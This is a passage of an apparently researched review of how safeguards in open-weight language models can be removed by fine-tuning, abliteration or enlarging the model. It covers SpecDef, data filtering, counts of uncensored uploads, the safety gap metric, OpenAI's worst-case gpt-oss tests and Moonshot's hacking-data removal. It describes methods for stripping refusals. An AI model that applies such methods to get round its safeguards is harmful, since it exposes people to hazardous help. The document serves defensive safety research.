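If L is 100, a learning rate of 0.01, or 1/L, takes x to 0 in one step. A learning rate of 0.03 takes it to −2x, so every step doubles the error and training diverges.

A large model has many directions with different curvatures, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them. Suppose the highest curvature is 100 and another direction has a curvature of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 0.1% of the remaining error in the lower-curvature direction, so halving that error takes about 700 steps. If the highest curvature rises to 10,000, the learning rate has to fall to 0.0001, and halving the error takes about 70,000 steps.

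For the best method that uses only slopes, the classical guarantee is that training comes within ε of the lowest loss after

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the solution. A hundredfold increase in L multiplies this number by about ten. The formula assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, and it gives a number of steps that is enough, not a number that is always necessary. Nguyen and colleagues made the same criticism of condition numbers, so the evidence that higher curvature slows real language models has to come from experiments.

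In practice, the learning rate also has a lower limit. Many language models stop learning below about 10⁻⁶ because the updates become too small to have any effect. If the curvature is so high that only smaller rates are stable, no practical learning rate works.

### SpecDef and its effect on ordinary users

Rosati and colleagues' method, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), raises curvature without changing the model's answers. Every weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output.

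A model with a single weight shows why this disrupts training. Suppose the weight is 2, so the output is 2x. SpecDef might rewrite this as 0.0002 × 10,000 × x, which gives the same output. Adding 0.0001 to the original weight changes the output to 2.0001x, but adding 0.0001 to the 0.0002 weight changes it to 3x. With a squared-error loss, the curvature for that smaller weight is 100 million times greater than for the original weight.

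For real networks, the researchers prove that the largest curvature is at least some multiple of the altered matrix's largest singular value. The multiple depends on the neighboring layers and on how well their directions line up. When they line up poorly, the guarantee is weak, and the developer may have to alter more layers.

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues used SpecDef to alter five layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model whose hazardous biology knowledge had already been suppressed by another method. With α at 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model on biology questions broke down within about 20 steps, at all five learning rates. They counted a run as broken down when the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, doubled. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general tests by at most one percentage point, even with α at a billion.

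A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training until they destabilize it. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning took an average of 293 steps to push the unprotected Llama model past the harmfulness target. With the multiplier α at 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 33 steps with a harmfulness of 0.67, and not all of them had broken down. Every run failed at every learning rate only when α was one million.

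SpecDef disrupts training on any data, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. A clinic could not accidentally weaken the model's refusals by retraining it on its own letters, because it could not retrain the model at all. SpecDef therefore fails the trainability condition, since it prevents accidental drift partly by preventing useful adaptation. It also interferes with compression, because the model became numerically unstable when the researchers quantized the altered weights. Someone trying to make a smaller copy would break the model rather than make it unsafe.

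This safeguard could suit a developer who expects people to run a model exactly as released. Most people who want to adapt an open-weight model would have a reason to undo the safeguard. According to the paper, a future version might raise curvature only for particular kinds of data.

### What the theorem rules out

The security half of the paper covers an attacker who knows how the defense works. Its first result applies to networks of weight matrices with activation functions between them, if the inputs are bounded and the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not amplify signals much, which is roughly true of most modern models. Under these assumptions, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices.

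The second result shows how an informed attacker can reverse such a change by enlarging the model. If the largest singular value in the protected model is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k), without changing the model's answers, by making the model about k times as large.

If M is a million, doubling the size reduces it to 1,000, tripling reduces it to 100, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10. To make the attacker double k, the defender has to square M. The k an attacker needs therefore grows only in proportion to the logarithm of M, and a stronger version of SpecDef cannot change this.

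Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on SmolLM2-360M after protecting every layer. With multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million, restoring normal training required about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters. At the largest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra memory and time are minor for a model this small. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase would exclude many attackers, though not a government.

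The theorem covers only defenses that slow training by raising curvature. The paper extends the conclusion to any method that tries to maximize the time harmful training takes, but its appendix supports a narrower reading. The appendix reports that models defended with RepNoise, TAR and several other methods have singular values much like those of the undefended model. It concludes that these methods do not work by raising curvature and that the framework does not rule them out as a class. Filtering the training data is also outside the theorem, because it works by keeping knowledge out of the model. The theorem therefore proves that one family of defenses cannot give security, but leaves open whether other defenses could resist tampering.

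### How quickly earlier defenses failed

The same paper has some of the best evidence that removing safeguards takes little training. Rosati and colleagues took publicly released models with ten earlier defenses and retrained each at up to five learning rates. They trained on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions, in batches of six, and tested on another 255. They stopped a run when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps needed to pass 60% for five of the defenses. ELM and RMU are methods that suppress knowledge after pre-training.

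| Model | Accuracy before attack | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5×10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not in 510 | 126 |

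The attacker chooses the learning rate, so the most important measure of a defense is the fewest steps an attack needs at any rate. By that measure, the strongest of the four defenses applied after pre-training raised the number of steps from 10 to 66. TAR looks almost unbreakable at the lowest learning rate, with accuracy of only 30.7% after 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a different rate.

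The filtered model's 126 steps in the sweep can't be compared directly with the resistance to as many as 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported, because the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained on biology papers, at about 30,000 tokens per step, to see whether the model would learn the subject. The sweep's 126 steps amount to 756 short questions, taken from the same test that measured success.

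A model trained on practice questions also learns how to take the test. WMDP's biology section is easy to game, so the model's score can rise a good deal without it learning much biology. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about how fast a filtered model can learn hazardous biology. It is stronger evidence against RMU, RepNoise and TAR, whose underlying models had learned the material in pre-training.

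### Absent knowledge and hidden knowledge

Safeguards are arguably easy to remove mainly when they hide knowledge the model has already learned, rather than keep the model from learning it.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. In their simplest example, a model predicts aX, the right answer is X, and a starts at 0. The model's output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at the start, so a single training step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and makes the model perfect. How fast a model can learn something depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on the information it already contains.

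They then returned to the Deep Ignorance models, rescaled some of the weights without changing the models' answers, and trained the models on WMDP questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

A different rescaling of the unfiltered model made it train more slowly than the filtered one. The paper concludes from this that the resistance reported for Deep Ignorance is "simply artifacts of the parameterization". That claim goes further than the data. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, but the filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, though that difference is uncertain with three runs per model. The researchers had also sped up the filtered model in this comparison but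 not the unfiltered one. The experiment again used short training on exam questions and did not repeat the longer training on papers. The paper's discussion more carefully describes the result as limiting what developers can certify, not as evidence that filtering isn't useful.

A test on protein language models gives a more direct estimate of the cost of teaching a model missing knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They left all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data, then fine-tuned each model on viral proteins until it matched a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost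 $47 to $79.

Teaching the models knowledge they lacked still took few resources. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data. That work is easy for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public, but instructions that few people have written down would be much harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they measured skill at prediction tasks, not the ability to cause harm.

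Fine-tuning can also partly undo filtering by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, it also got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. O'Brien and colleagues did not see this recovery after training on Wikipedia, perhaps because Wikipedia has less in common with hazardous biology than non-viral proteins have with viral ones.

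A model may also not need harmful knowledge in its weights to provide it. Casper and colleagues note that a model with a search tool can look up harmful information, and that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses this. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field might search it less effectively. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

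### The price of removal over time

A safeguard in released weights has to work for as long as people keep copies of the file, while computing gets cheaper. If removal has to cost at least B after t years, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, the cost at release must be at least

C₀ = B × rᵗ.

Estimates of today's cost of removing safeguards start from the attack on Deep Ignorance, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At $5 per processor-hour, that is $170, or roughly $200. Maiwald and colleagues note that this time covered four separate attacks and estimate that one costs about $50. Both estimates include only computing, and they may be too low for complete removal, since O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as still resisting attacks of this length.

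The rate of decline is less certain. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a Stanford estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year (a factor of 1.4). The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. Together, these estimates imply that costs fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The table shows what removal would have to cost at release to still cost $10,000 three years later.

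| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Cost needed at release | Compared with $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | about $27,000 | about 140 times |
| 4.2 times | 74 times | about $740,000 | about 3,700 times |

The higher rate may overstate the problem. Epoch AI's estimate is for training new models, and an attacker who fine-tunes a fixed set of weights benefits from only some of the same improvements. The rate applies better to the cost of training a replacement model. If a model costs $10 million to train today and that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, training an equivalent would cost about $135,000 in three years. No safeguard could impose a higher cost than that on an attacker, who could train the equivalent instead.

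Safeguards are harder to remove from larger models, at least when the safeguards are built in during pre-training. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, restoring the missing ability took three to six times as much computation in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 650-million-parameter one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that larger filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning better. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), extra computing power improves filtered models more slowly on the removed subject.

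*DETER* (2026) suppresses knowledge of a subject during pre-training, and undoing this took more than five times as much fine-tuning in its largest model as in its smallest. RMU showed no such trend. At the largest size, undoing the pre-training suppression took nearly fourteen times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

If the cost of undoing filtering kept rising in proportion to model size beyond Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, it would reach $27,000 at 1 to 1.7 trillion parameters and $740,000 at 28 to 47 trillion. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from protein models to models at least several hundred times larger. Still, they suggest that filtering might provide a lasting barrier in the very largest models under the slower rate of decline, but probably not in small ones.

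### Whether a removable safeguard is worthless

The claim that attackers can always remove a safeguard concerns only the worst case. A safeguard that anyone could remove on purpose with fairly little effort would still be useful against accidental drift if it survived most customer-service fine-tuning.

Barriers can also stop some attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on existing tools, skilled developers who can do cheap fine-tuning on one machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. If removing safeguards cost $10,000 and took real expertise, that would deter most people in the first two groups, but it would do much less to deter someone who could already afford to turn a dangerous biological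 design into a weapon.

However, these groups are not independent. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a safeguard and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard can keep such copies out of circulation only if it deters everyone who is able to remove it and willing to share the modified model. This is more plausible for safeguards against hazardous knowledge than for refusals, because far more people are annoyed by refusals than want a model that can explain how to make a weapon.

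A temporary barrier can also give society time to put other protections in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on society's resilience, including stronger cyber defenses and mandatory checks on synthetic DNA orders. Three years of protection are much more valuable if those measures will be ready by then than if nobody is working on them.

Gomes argues that restricting the release of weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place, since customers can also fine-tune many closed models. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Gomes's comparison is a good reason to hold fine-tuning services to the same tests as open weights, but a weaker reason to treat the two kinds of release as equally risky, because the provider of a closed model keeps controls that nobody has over a downloaded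 file.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones, avoiding the provider monitoring that would make it harder to search the closed models directly.

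## Evidence from released open-weight models

People have removed the safeguards from released models and published the modified versions thousands of times. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted these versions on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models. They searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the 17,727 uploads they found, which led them to reject 30% as false matches.

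The remaining 12,360 uploads date from January 2024 to early March 2026. They consist of 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets. The number of originals is the best measure of how often people removed safeguards, but it is approximate. No human checked GPT-5's decisions, and the researchers did not measure how many models it wrongly included or missed. The count also excludes models on other websites and models kept private.

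In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues also cite a count of 8,608 by Sokhansanj (2025). The three studies searched in different ways, so their totals don't show a trend.

According to monthly figures from Garcia and colleagues, people published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. An automated tool released around that time reduced the work to a single command, and in early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. At that share, other methods would still have produced about 155 a month, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

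On average, each original has 2.4 compressed copies, in formats that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts the models from one of the three, but that does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Once one person has removed a safeguard and shared the result, others can therefore use that model without having to remove the safeguard themselves.

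### What a count leaves out

A model advertised as uncensored may still refuse some requests. The models Sokhansanj studied complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Abliterated models may refuse less often. In a pilot test reported in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on them.

The number of uploads is also weak evidence of use. Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but a few popular models raise that average. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. One person or automated system can also download the same file many times, so download counts don't measure the number of users.

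To get closer to actual use, Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model with its safeguards removed. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they generate malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group, 37%, were general-purpose chatbots. The classification describes what the software is for, but does not show whether anyone has used it to cause harm or could have done the same with another tool.

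Image models provide more direct evidence of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### The scarce record of accidents

Well-documented cases of accidental drift in released models are hard to find, and there seems to be no count of ordinary fine-tuned or compressed models that lost a safeguard without anyone noticing. A search like the one by Garcia and colleagues could not produce this count, because it relies mainly on models' names and descriptions, and developers don't report a loss they haven't noticed.

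The lack of records is not evidence that accidents are rare. One of the three large redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were in the count of compressed copies with safeguards removed. Probably nobody has tested the refusals of all the others. A researcher could estimate the accident rate by randomly sampling ordinary modified models from Hugging Face and comparing each one's refusals with its original's. Without such a survey, the evidence on accidents comes almost entirely from experiments.

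### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous help a model can give once its safeguards are gone. They define effective dangerous capability as

E = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing, as scored by StrongREJECT. The safety gap is E for the changed model minus E for the original.

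The toolkit treats accidental and intentional removal as separate threat models. To test intentional removal, the researchers either fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or used abliteration. To test accidental removal, they fine-tuned each model on 50 or 1,000 examples with safe answers. The table shows their biology results for Llama models. The gaps in the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

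| Model size (parameters) | Compliance, original | Compliance, 1,000 harmless examples | Compliance, 51 harmful examples | Gap, harmless | Gap, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 26% | 58% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 3% | 66% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0% | 86% | 73% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 18% | 66% | 78% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 3% | 77% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

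Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. Accuracy on WMDP biology, a test of hazardous knowledge, rose from 57% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. However, the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one, partly because its original version already answered 18% of the dangerous requests.

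A small gap can also mean that a model had little protection to lose. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 74% of the dangerous biology requests as released and only 51% after harmful fine-tuning, so its gap was about −0.15. The largest Qwen2.5 model's gap was about 0.60. The measure is also indirect because it multiplies results from two sets of questions. The researchers acknowledge that it may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than WMDP's harmless ones.

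Surprisingly, 1,000 harmless examples did more damage to the 8-billion-parameter model than 51 harmful ones, even though many of the harmless examples were refusals of harmful requests. Longer training is probably part of the reason, since the harmless run took 62 steps and the harmful run took 8. The toolkit also tunes training settings automatically. If that search favored settings that raised compliance, the results from harmless data represent an unusually bad accident, as TamperBench's do.

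A user might notice such an accident, because the quality of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to trivia questions fell from 93% to 81%. Harmful fine-tuning reduced it to 70%. Abliteration left it at 92% while raising compliance to 98%, so the most effective deliberate change was also the hardest to detect by checking quality.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Few developers report testing how weight modification affects their models' safety. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken measures they did not report.

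*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals, and evaluates what the model could do after that. The hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialized data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train an equivalent model from scratch.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that meet a goal. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and laboratory procedures and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag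 challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

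In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. Every version scored below o3. On simulated networks that required a series of attacks, all models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints.

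OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The other open-weight models did not get the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion more cautious. However, the training data was fairly small, and the study did not include further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker might therefore get more out of the model than the researchers did.

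Because the study assumes that the safeguard will fail, its conclusion depends on how capable the model is and what else is available, not on tamper resistance. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail over time, since successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

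By 2026, open-weight models had become much better at hacking, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it increased this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

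Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

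The removal therefore reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from training in coding and other general skills. If so, an honest company that trains the model to code better might unintentionally make it better at hacking too.

According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government evaluators found that the safeguards on the earlier model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Since refusals were not a strong barrier, limiting what the model can do was a more useful goal than training it to refuse.

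Moonshot's comparison shows how capable the model is as released, but not how quickly an attacker could restore the missing skills. Restoring them may be fairly easy, since Moonshot removed material only from later training and public descriptions of software flaws are plentiful. Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by November 4, 2026, but by early December no independent test of how quickly the skills can be restored seems to have appeared.

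Like OpenAI, Moonshot justified its release by comparing its model with others. Maier reports that the company did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considered K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as those checking old code for flaws. The comparison relies on Moonshot's internal test, so outsiders can't repeat it.

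### Who is responsible for a modified model

European rules on general-purpose models mainly use the amount of computation used in a modification to decide when the modifier takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. A modifier who exceeds it counts as a provider, with duties limited to the modification.

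Almost nobody who removes a safeguard, deliberately or by accident, would reach that threshold. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models, for example, was about 600 times below it, and abliteration involves no training at all. By this criterion, neither a clinic that accidentally weakens a model's refusals nor a person who deliberately deletes them normally becomes a provider.

The EU's AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, takes on the provider's duties regardless of how little computation it used. The rule depends on the system's purpose and how the change affects its compliance with the law. Someone who uses a modified model to commit a crime is still subject to criminal law, where intent often matters.

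NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), concerns deliberate misuse, so intent determines which risks it covers. Because the guidance is voluntary, it does not make someone who modifies a model legally responsible.

Neither OpenAI, in its study, nor Moonshot, in its stated reasons, gives separate expectations for accidental and deliberate changes. OpenAI comes closest, because Wallace and colleagues note that harmless training in science or cybersecurity can produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but they tested only deliberate changes. The Safety Gap Toolkit does separate the two cases, but it comes from FAR.AI, a research organization that did not develop the models it tested. A company that wants to fine-tune gpt-oss on its customer-service letters can learn from OpenAI's study what an expert attacker might achieve with the model, but not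 how often training like its own would weaken refusals.
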